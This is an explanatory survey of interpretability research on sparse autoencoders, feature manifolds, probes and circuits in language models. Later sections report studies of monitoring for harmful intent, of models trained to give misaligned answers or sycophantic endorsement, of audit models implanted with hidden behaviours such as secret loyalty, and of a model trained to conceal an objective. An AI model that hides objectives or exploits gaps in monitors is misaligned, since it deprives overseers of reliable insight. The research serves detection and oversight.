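Copying only the "Monday" latent from a Tuesday prompt has the same result as the first row, so the latent fails an interchange test. Copying all seven latents passes the test, so only the group represents the variable, which is the day of the week. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is why steering with single latents is often ineffective or brittle, since it pushes the activation off the curve.

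### How models use the circle

Engels and colleagues changed the day at the weekday token in the question. Their experiment shows that later layers get the day from the circle, but not that they compute the answer by moving around it. Llama-3.1-8B apparently uses ordinary addition instead. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that for "six months after August" the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts this to February in later layers.

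Researchers used distributed alignment search to find where the model represents the sum at the last token, then copied that representation between tasks. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14 or 114. The model gave the predicted answer in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too large by 100. The copied activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The addition takes place around layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25. Someone who saw only the circles for the question and the answer could easily have concluded, wrongly, that this model computes the answer by rotating in steps of one twelfth.

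The points between the days also seem to mean less than the circle suggests. Engels and colleagues observed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

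Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation toward the centre of the circle instead of toward the other day, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle in layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Steering in layer 28, close to the output, gave smoother changes. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. However, part of the step pattern comes from the weekday words in the output, and they acknowledge that finding a region where the output changes little may not reliably identify a real state.

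If they are right, one latent per day describes this variable's values better than a smooth circle, because the circle adds positions the model doesn't use. The seven latents still describe one variable, so an intervention has to change them together.

### Rotation and lookup in addition

Numbers are a harder case because there are so many of them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that each model represents a number $a$ as a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

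$$h_a=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^\top,\qquad T=2,5,10,100.$$

The matrix $C$ maps these nine quantities into the activation space. The circle with period 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the line gives the number's size.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tested the helix in GPT-J by running the model on a different sum and replacing the activation at the first number with the helix fitted to the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21. Copying the real activation raised it by 8.34, and copying only nine principal components of the activation raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore keeps most of what the model needs for addition. It did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple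 equation, so the model's representation of numbers probably has further structure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add numbers by adding their angles on the circles, like turning the hand of a clock. In 36 + 59, the last digits 6 and 9 lie at 216 and 324 degrees on the circle with period 10. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where the digit 5 lies. The other circles work the same way, and all the circles together determine the answer, 95.

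The attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) suggest a different picture for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of the paper, one latent is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. This looks like an entry in a memorised addition table. It determines only the last digit, so something else has to supply the size of the sum.

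The rotation and lookup-table accounts may describe the same mechanism. Each last digit corresponds to an angle, so a latent for 6 and 9 covers one small region of a surface on which both angles vary. A rotation would produce the correct answer in every region, and a sparse dictionary could still describe it region by region. Lookup latents are therefore weak evidence that the network uses a table.

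Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. Removing 28 neurons in layer 18 reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the others in that layer's MLP reduced it only to 86 percent. The same neurons also contribute to tasks about months, weekdays and hours. In the task about hours, for example, one neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this neuron resembles a table entry, but it belongs to a group that writes to the circle with period 5, and the sum of the group's outputs points to the correct remainder.

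The accounts predict different results for some interventions. Two of the 28 neurons handle only whether the sum is odd or even. Removing them made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A latent that links 6 and 9 to 5 combines parity with the other information about the digit, so a graph made only of such latents has no part whose removal would have the same effect. The evidence for circles in Llama is also incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answer by setting positions on the circles only after enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. Results from Llama also do not establish how Claude adds, so comparing the accounts would require both kinds of test on the same model.

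### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the most complete study of a curved variable, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The input doesn't include the width or the number of characters in the current line, so the model has to work out both. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word needs 10 more, including its space and full stop. That makes 52, so the model should predict a line break.

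The researchers started with an attribution graph based on a dictionary of 10 million latents. In this graph, latents for the current character count and the line width activate latents for the number of characters remaining. These combine with latents for the planned next word to predict the line break.

Ten latents track the current character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. The ranges overlap and widen at higher counts, and usually two latents are active at a time. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation between these averages, which formed a twisting curve similar to a helix. The ten latents reconstructed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

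The model uses the whole curve, although a linear probe predicted the count very well ($R^2$ = 0.985), which could suggest that the model represents it along a single direction. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Within these dimensions, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

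The curve makes it easier to compare the count $i$ with the line width $k$. An attention head compares two vectors by a product. If both quantities lay along a single line, the product $ik$ would simply grow with either number and would not show when they are close. On a circle, a head can first rotate the count forward by an amount corresponding to $\epsilon$ characters. The comparison then gives

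$$\cos\bigl(\omega(i+\epsilon-k)\bigr),$$

where $\omega$ is the angle per character. This is largest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain. The curve in Claude is more complicated than a circle, but several heads in the model do something similar. They attend to the previous line break, where the model represents the width, when the count is slightly below it.

The model uses several such heads with different offsets, and their sum distinguishes all the relevant distances. A single head cannot distinguish them all. In the circle example, a head with $\epsilon=11$ gives the same score for 5 and 17 remaining characters, because both differ from 11 by 6. One of the real heads also fails to distinguish 5 from 17.

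Near the end of the network, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it is too long. On real text, this boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Many heads also compute the count together. In the first layer, five heads each add a nearly straight piece, and the pieces sum to a curve that predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Including heads from the second layer, for a total of 11, raises the $R^2$ to 0.97.

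The account also led to a successful prediction about new inputs. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted it into the ordinary prompt, it drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. They tried 180 two-character strings in all. Most had only moderate effects, and most of those with strong effects were associated with code or used as separators.

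### What tiling costs

The curve makes this account much shorter. If ten latents represented the count and ten the width, describing one head's comparison would take up to 100 connections between them, while the geometric description needs one rotation and its offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work a "complexity tax". They regard the graph as true but needlessly complicated, which fits Olah's distinction between faithfulness and simplicity.

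For line breaks, the evidence mostly supports the latents. They reconstruct the curve well, and interventions on the curve confirm the main steps of the graph. The latents also helped the researchers find the mechanism. The researchers had first tried probes and patching, with little success, because they did not know that the count and the width were separate variables or that the model represents the width only at line breaks.

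But the latents that tile a curve give a true picture of it only when someone groups them correctly. At first, the researchers saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial text. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same representation in open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared position latents with automatically generated descriptions and found cases where the descriptions failed. A description based on the texts that most activate a latent may mention a kind of document and omit the count.

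Matching two prompts' graphs latent by latent can also make one mechanism look like two. A line of 40 characters and one of 100 activate different count latents, even if the same heads perform the same comparison. Some count latents respond to other variables too. Three count latents were active between about 20 and 45 characters, but one was more active on wide lines and another near the end of a line.

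For other curves, the tiles are often less tidy. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the curve's dimensions and is active together along its whole length.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many redundant latents overlap, and no small group is enough.

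Researchers planted 48 shapes, such as circles and spirals, in 128 dimensions and trained TopK SAEs on them. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. In Llama-3.1-8B, they tested five SAE designs on curves for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. The reconstructions kept improving until they included far more latents than the curve had dimensions, so the SAEs were spreading each curve across too many latents. On the curve for years, some latents were active every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade. A graph that kept only the strongest few latents could therefore lose the decade or the last digit.

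These curves could also explain some of the differences between training runs. A circle has no natural starting point, so two SAEs could tile it equally well with different latents. The character count starts at zero, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is why dictionaries of different sizes tiled it in nearly the same way.

### Do curves crowd out other features?

More seriously, tiling common curves could use up the latents needed for rare features, leaving some of those features out of the dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when this should happen.

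In their model, the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a feature $n$ latents reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra tiles keep helping, but only slowly. An SAE with $N$ latents should divide them among the features so that the total loss is as low as possible. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that receive any latents grows as

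$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because it used so many latents on a single common curve.

These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are plausible but uncertain. If each latent in the Gemma Scope SAEs matches one feature, the latents' activation frequencies suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. The researchers measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 when they trained SAEs on the surfaces of artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions.

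The best argument against crowding is that real features vary in strength. When the researchers also varied the points' distance from the centre, extra latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent activates when a weighted sum exceeds a fixed threshold. On a circle of radius 1, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active only for points within 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it is active within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. Latents that each cover a narrow range of angles therefore stop working when strength varies. This argument does not cover TopK SAEs, which keep only the largest activations instead of applying a fixed threshold.

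Language models also show little sign of severe crowding. Very fine tiles should have nearly identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, they examined the latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, and in every case the neighbour was never active. The stable tiling of character counts also suggests that crowding is not severe. The dilution in Llama shows that curves can still take up more latents than necessary, and Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether this makes real SAEs miss many rare features.

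### Finding curves and representing them as groups

Researchers can try to repair a tiled dictionary by grouping the latents that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, but this can fail because latents for the same curve can point in different directions. In the weekday example, latents for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, while latents for days three apart have a similarity of −0.90. Latents that together capture a curve may also be at right angles to each other.

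Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together. They record each latent as on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Bigr).$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures its direct relation to latent $j$. $J_{ij}$ should be positive when two latents capture a curve together. It should be negative when they cover separate stretches of it, because one tends to be off when the other is on. Either sign can therefore indicate that two latents belong to the same curve.

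Bhalla and colleagues tested this on nine latents in Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often latents are active together separated the three groups most clearly, while comparing the latents' directions did not recover them. Without labels, the Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The test with known groups was small. The researchers call the method "a workaround, not a solution" and consider it unreliable when latents respond to several things.

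Another approach is to make groups the basic units of the dictionary. In its simplest form, such a dictionary reconstructs an activation as

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_g D_gz_g,$$

where each $D_g$ contains several directions and $z_g$ gives a position among them. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active groups. A single group with two directions could hold the whole weekday circle, and copying its two numbers from a Tuesday prompt would change Monday to Tuesday without anyone having to choose the right latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this idea to the circle of months and measures a group's activity by the length of $z_g$.

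Groups still need a suitable size. Weekdays take up two dimensions and the character count about six, so a dictionary with only two-dimensional groups would still have to split the count across several groups. A two-dimensional group could also represent every point in its plane, including points between Monday and Tuesday that Llama does not seem to use.

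## Harmful intent: information a probe finds and the dictionary loses

SAE latents can split a weekday or a character count into pieces without losing any information about it. Monitoring a model for danger depends on the stronger assumption that if no latent for X is active, the network is not representing X. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind cast doubt on this assumption by comparing SAE latents with ordinary linear probes as detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts.

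### Latents and probes on the same prompts

The study used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. For training, the researchers combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general collection. They added jailbreaks (text designed to make a model comply) to some of the harmful requests. They also created harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as ones that ask only how many words a harmful request contains.

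Another 3,850 test prompts came mostly from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the 4,046 training prompts. A detector that had learned only the quirks of the training data should do badly on them.

The score was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe on the activations at layer 20 scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

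One possible cause was that the SAEs had not been trained on real conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore continued training them on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data did about as well. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data made no significant difference. That comparison was noisy, but it suggests that a shortage of relevant examples probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

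### Spread out or lost

A probe on 20 latents could fail because the information is spread over many more latents, or because it is in the reconstruction error. For a probe with direction $w$, the score divides into two parts:

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot\hat{x}+w\cdot\varepsilon,\qquad w\cdot\hat{x}=\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)+w\cdot b.$$

A probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ can therefore use information from every active latent. If harmful intent were only spread across many latents, this probe should do about as well as one on the raw activations.

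Smith and colleagues trained probes on the reconstructions and found that they scored lower by these amounts:

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With extra chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the original SAE's loss of 0.048 means the probe misranked about one pair in 20, instead of about one in 1,000. Chat training recovered only about a fifth of this loss, though it closed half of the gap for probes that used only a few latents. It may have done more to concentrate the information in fewer latents than to restore what was missing.

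The reconstructions still contained enough information to classify familiar prompts almost perfectly. Part of the later failure could come from the new probe learning a less reliable pattern, even if the reconstructions preserved a better one. Applying the raw probe's direction separately to $\hat{x}$ and $\varepsilon$ would help distinguish this from a loss of information in the reconstructions.

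In other models, a dictionary can keep most of the information. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) tested SAEs on a model that predicts protein structures. A probe on the raw activations detected strands, a common structural element, with an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.51 for the best single latent. But across the structural concepts in the main part of the model, a probe on all the latents reached about 97 percent of the raw probe's F1. Someone who checked only single latents would have greatly underestimated how much information this dictionary kept.

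### What the gap says about SAEs

The linear probe can decode harmful intent, but the study did not test whether Gemma uses the probe's direction. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. The probe could be combining many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might have no latent for harmful intent. Alternatively, the SAE could have missed a concept the model does have, or learned it badly.

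Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that probes on a few latents are a poor test of a dictionary. Even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, a classifier restricted to a few of its latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the classifier may use. This objection applies less to the probes on reconstructions, which weren't limited to a few latents.

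A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is important to detect, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause. The team member also stressed that the team had changed direction because of several results, including failed attempts at other tasks and known faults such as absorption. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research lower priority. They planned to study models trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models. They expected SAEs to remain useful for some purposes but thought the field had invested too much in them.

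SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two original datasets responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental pattern, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

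### More than a hundred other tasks

Harmful intent could be an unusually bad case for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five kinds of probe on raw activations from Gemma-2-9B. They used 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a person plays basketball. They trained the SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes.

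In practice, a researcher would try several methods and keep the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. Including them also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels, they compared the methods directly, and SAE probes again did worse on average.

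SAE probes that read only the last token beat the other methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised that share to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent when the other methods could also combine information from several tokens.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example through translation, and SAE probes often generalised worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not activate on the French phrase. A person who trusted the label "mentions of living rooms" would wrongly conclude that the French text mentioned none.

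These experiments do not establish how well the dictionaries describe the network. Much like Marks, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true features might give probes only a small advantage.

### How much a silent latent can tell

The value of a silent latent depends on how often it is active when X is present. Call this share $s$, and let $q$ be the share of inputs without X on which the latent is active. If the latent is silent, Bayes' rule gives

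$$\text{odds of X after silence}=\text{odds of X before}\times\frac{1-s}{1-q}.$$

When $q$ is close to zero and $s=0.99$, a latent's failure to fire reduces the odds of X a hundredfold. With $s=0.5$, it only halves them. The "living room" latent had a high $s$ on English prompts, but its failure to fire on the French phrase was almost no evidence that the concept was absent.

The rest of the prompt can also change $s$. In a TopK SAE, a new latent can become active only if another turns off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studies a related problem in SAEs without this fixed limit. When the prompt adds compatible adjectives to a noun, latents that were active for the noun turn off, so part of the pattern that identified it is lost even though the noun is still there.

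Sometimes the latent is active but its label is wrong. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent detected places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

To estimate $s$, a researcher needs examples that are known to contain X and resemble the inputs the monitor will receive. But the researcher could also use those examples to train a linear probe, which will usually detect X better. This makes it hard to justify relying on latents alone to claim that X is absent. Probes can also miss X, and the same formula applies to them.

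### What is in the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the reconstruction error is predictable, rather than random noise that could be lost with little effect. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma and Llama models and fitted a linear map from each activation $x$ to its error $\varepsilon$. The map explained 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A simpler linear probe explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length.

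A missing latent would produce this kind of predictable error. In the earlier example $x=3u+2v+0.5w$, a dictionary without $w$ leaves the error $(w\cdot x)\,w$, which is a linear function of $x$. If the dictionary instead has a latent for $w$ with a threshold of 0.6, the error is $0.5w$ when the coefficient of $w$ is 0.5 and zero when it is 0.8, so no linear map can predict it perfectly.

As dictionaries grew, the linear part of the error shrank, but in the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear part stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that larger dictionaries learn features that were previously missing, while the nonlinear part contains few such features. SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed their target less well than SAEs trained on the linear part, and their latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Choosing the active latents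 with a better search method hardly reduced the nonlinear error.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Larger dictionaries tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, and extrapolating the trends suggests that some linear error would remain even in very large dictionaries.

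Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary, as they were in the tests with planted features. Engels and colleagues cite a study by Templeton and colleagues in which the frequency of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods predicted whether dictionaries learned them. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million and accounts for 1 percent of the activation's squared length when it does. Leaving it out raises the average squared error by only about one hundred-millionth of the activations' average squared length. A monitor has to catch dangerous requests and deception even if they are rare, but the training reward for learning a concept depends only on how often it occurs and how much of the activation it accounts for, not on its importance.

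### The cost in training compute

The usual score for the damage from an SAE makes the loss look small. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, define it as

$$\frac{H_{\text{SAE}}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0},$$

where $H$ is the model's error in predicting text. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is its normal value, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the value with reconstructions in place of the activations, and $H_0$ is the value with the activations set to zero. If these are 2, 3 and 13, the score is 10/11, or 91 percent. But setting the activations to zero destroys the model's ability to predict text, so 91 percent of that distance can still leave a much worse model.

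The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposed measuring the compute needed to train an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The best result Bushnaq knew of was the GPT-4 test mentioned earlier, at 10 percent of the original compute. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs were between 1 and 10 percent, and that inserting SAEs at several layers, as circuit studies require, could be worse.

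People who replied to Bushnaq agreed that the usual score is misleading but pointed out that the conversion needs a reliable curve relating compute to prediction error, which is hard to obtain. One also argued that an SAE can be useful despite a large loss. This is reasonable for finding a few concepts, but the loss is more serious when claiming that a concept is absent, because the missing information could include that concept.

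Researchers can reduce the loss by adapting the model to the SAE. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to do this with a little extra training, which changes at most 3 percent of the parameters and uses 15 million tokens, according to a summary by IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics. The adapted model works much better with the SAE inserted, but it is no longer exactly the model the researchers set out to explain.

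### Finding concepts nobody specified

Defenders of SAEs argue that these comparisons test them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between acting on a known concept and discovering an unknown one. A researcher who wants to detect harmful intent can label examples and train a probe. But one who wants to find out what makes people click on headlines may not know which concepts to label, and an SAE supplies a long list of candidates.

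In one study Peng and colleagues describe, researchers trained an SAE on representations of headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and turned the latents' descriptions into hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model for ideas. Researchers can then test each hypothesis by labeling headlines directly, without using the latent. Peng and colleagues therefore think latents can be useful for discovery even if they are unreliable.

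Their argument works well for concepts on the list. Testing candidates can expose false ones, but it cannot reveal a concept for which the dictionary produced no candidate. Discovery with SAEs therefore gives little support to claims that a concept is absent, even when it succeeds. Other methods can also make some of the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to notice that many labels in a grammar dataset were wrong, then found that an ordinary probe could identify the same problem.

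OpenAI researchers have used latents to look for causes of bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then behaved badly in other areas too. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each latent direction $d_i$, they estimated its contribution to an answer as

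$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the answer's loss. A large positive value means that the activation is unusually strong in a direction that makes the answer more likely. They ranked latents by the difference between the bad and the good answers.

The formula uses only the latents' directions, not the encoder. A latent can therefore score high even if the SAE would have left it inactive, and information in the reconstruction error still counts if it lies along one of those directions. This makes it possible to detect a concept that the encoder misses, but a concept whose direction is outside the dictionary can still go unnoticed.

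Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered models with the top 100 latents and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Many of these latents changed the amount of misaligned behaviour by more than random latents typically did. Fewer did so among 100 latents chosen because their activations differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one.

The same latent ranked first in a second study, of a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53 percent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 percent. In ordinary web text it was most active on heated political arguments, so the researchers called it "provocative". The result is good evidence that the direction influences both behaviours, but it does not show that the latent is a variable for misalignment. Nor would an answer be shown to be safe because the latent was inactive.

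### Audits where the answer is known

Researchers can test discovery tools by giving a model a hidden behaviour and asking an investigator to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty. An AI agent investigates them with 13 sets of tools. Anthropic reports that the best tools only send prompts to the model, using a second model to help write varied prompts. Tools that read activations helped mainly with the easier targets. Even tools that produced accurate evidence often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove that the relevant latent was missing.

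The results may also not apply to behaviours that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that developers of such tests implant the behaviours through narrow training, whose details can affect how well a tool performs. The paper instead evaluates tools, including SAEs, on unexpected behaviours found in ordinary transcripts.

A smaller audit, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, applied a public SAE to a model that Anthropic had trained to hide an objective. When the analysis covered only the model's responses, 43 latents differed significantly between responses that concealed the objective and responses that confessed it. Some of these differences came from the deceptive training, and others from language patterns the original model already had. The differences disappeared when the analysis averaged the latents over the whole conversation,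 including the user's messages.

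## Subject–verb agreement: how much of a circuit lies in the reconstruction error

Researchers can use subject–verb agreement to test directly how much a network relies on the information in the reconstruction error. To continue "The girl that the assistants hate" correctly, a model has to give "goes" a higher probability than "go", so its prediction must depend on the singular "girl" and not on the plural "assistants" in between. Marks and colleagues traced how two models do this, using a method that treats the error as part of the circuit. Researchers can then remove the error and see whether the model still predicts the correct verb.

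### Building a sparse feature circuit

The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The score $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". Marks and colleagues use SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output of every layer. Each latent and each reconstruction error, at each token position, is a node. A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first prompt but the node $a$ takes its value from the second:

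$$\mathrm{IE}(a)=m\bigl(x_{\text{clean}}\mid \mathrm{do}(a=a_{\text{patch}})\bigr)-m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

If $m$ is −3 for "The teacher", and copying one latent's value from "The teachers" raises $m$ to −1, that latent has an indirect effect of 2.

Measuring every effect this way would take a separate run for each node, and the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have more than a million latents at each token. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate, which multiplies the change in the node by the slope of $m$:

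$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(a)=\nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\cdot(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once, but it assumes the slope stays constant. Suppose $m=\max(0,\,a-1)$ and $a$ rises from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the slope at ten points between the two values of $a$. Seven of the ten points are above 1, so the average slope is 0.7 and the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$. In the real models, attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients.

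They average each node's effect over all the prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose average is above a threshold. They select edges in a similar way. Averaging favours nodes that have a small effect on every prompt over nodes that have a large effect on a few. One of their circuits uses a threshold of 0.1, which would keep a latent with an effect of 0.15 on every prompt but drop a latent with an effect of 2 on one prompt in 100 and none on the rest, because its average would be 0.02.

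### What the circuits contain

Fairly small circuits accounted for most of the behaviour. About 100 nodes were enough for a faithfulness above one half in Pythia-70M, and about 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 units, respectively, to reach one half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because an error node counts as one node but is a whole vector, with 2,304 numbers in Gemma. Arora and colleagues later traced the same task with neuron circuits about as small as those made of latents.

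To keep the number of labels manageable in the circuits that people read, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that left even fewer nodes, 86 for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. Some latents in these circuits detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect the start and end of the relative clause ("that the assistants hate"). Attention moves the subject's number to the clause's last word, where further latents promote the matching verb form. Gemma also has latents that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase.

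This is a plausible account of agreement, but both circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21. In the labelled version of the Pythia circuit that Marks and colleagues presented in 2025, 17 of the 86 nodes are error nodes. Researchers cannot label an error node from the texts that activate it, so they can only guess its role from its position in the graph.

The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. The scores therefore provide little evidence about how the model first distinguishes singular from plural nouns.

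### Removing the errors

Without error nodes, the circuit would leave out anything the SAEs had missed, and nothing would show that it was missing. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs, the circuits lost some performance. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and adding more latents could not make up for it.

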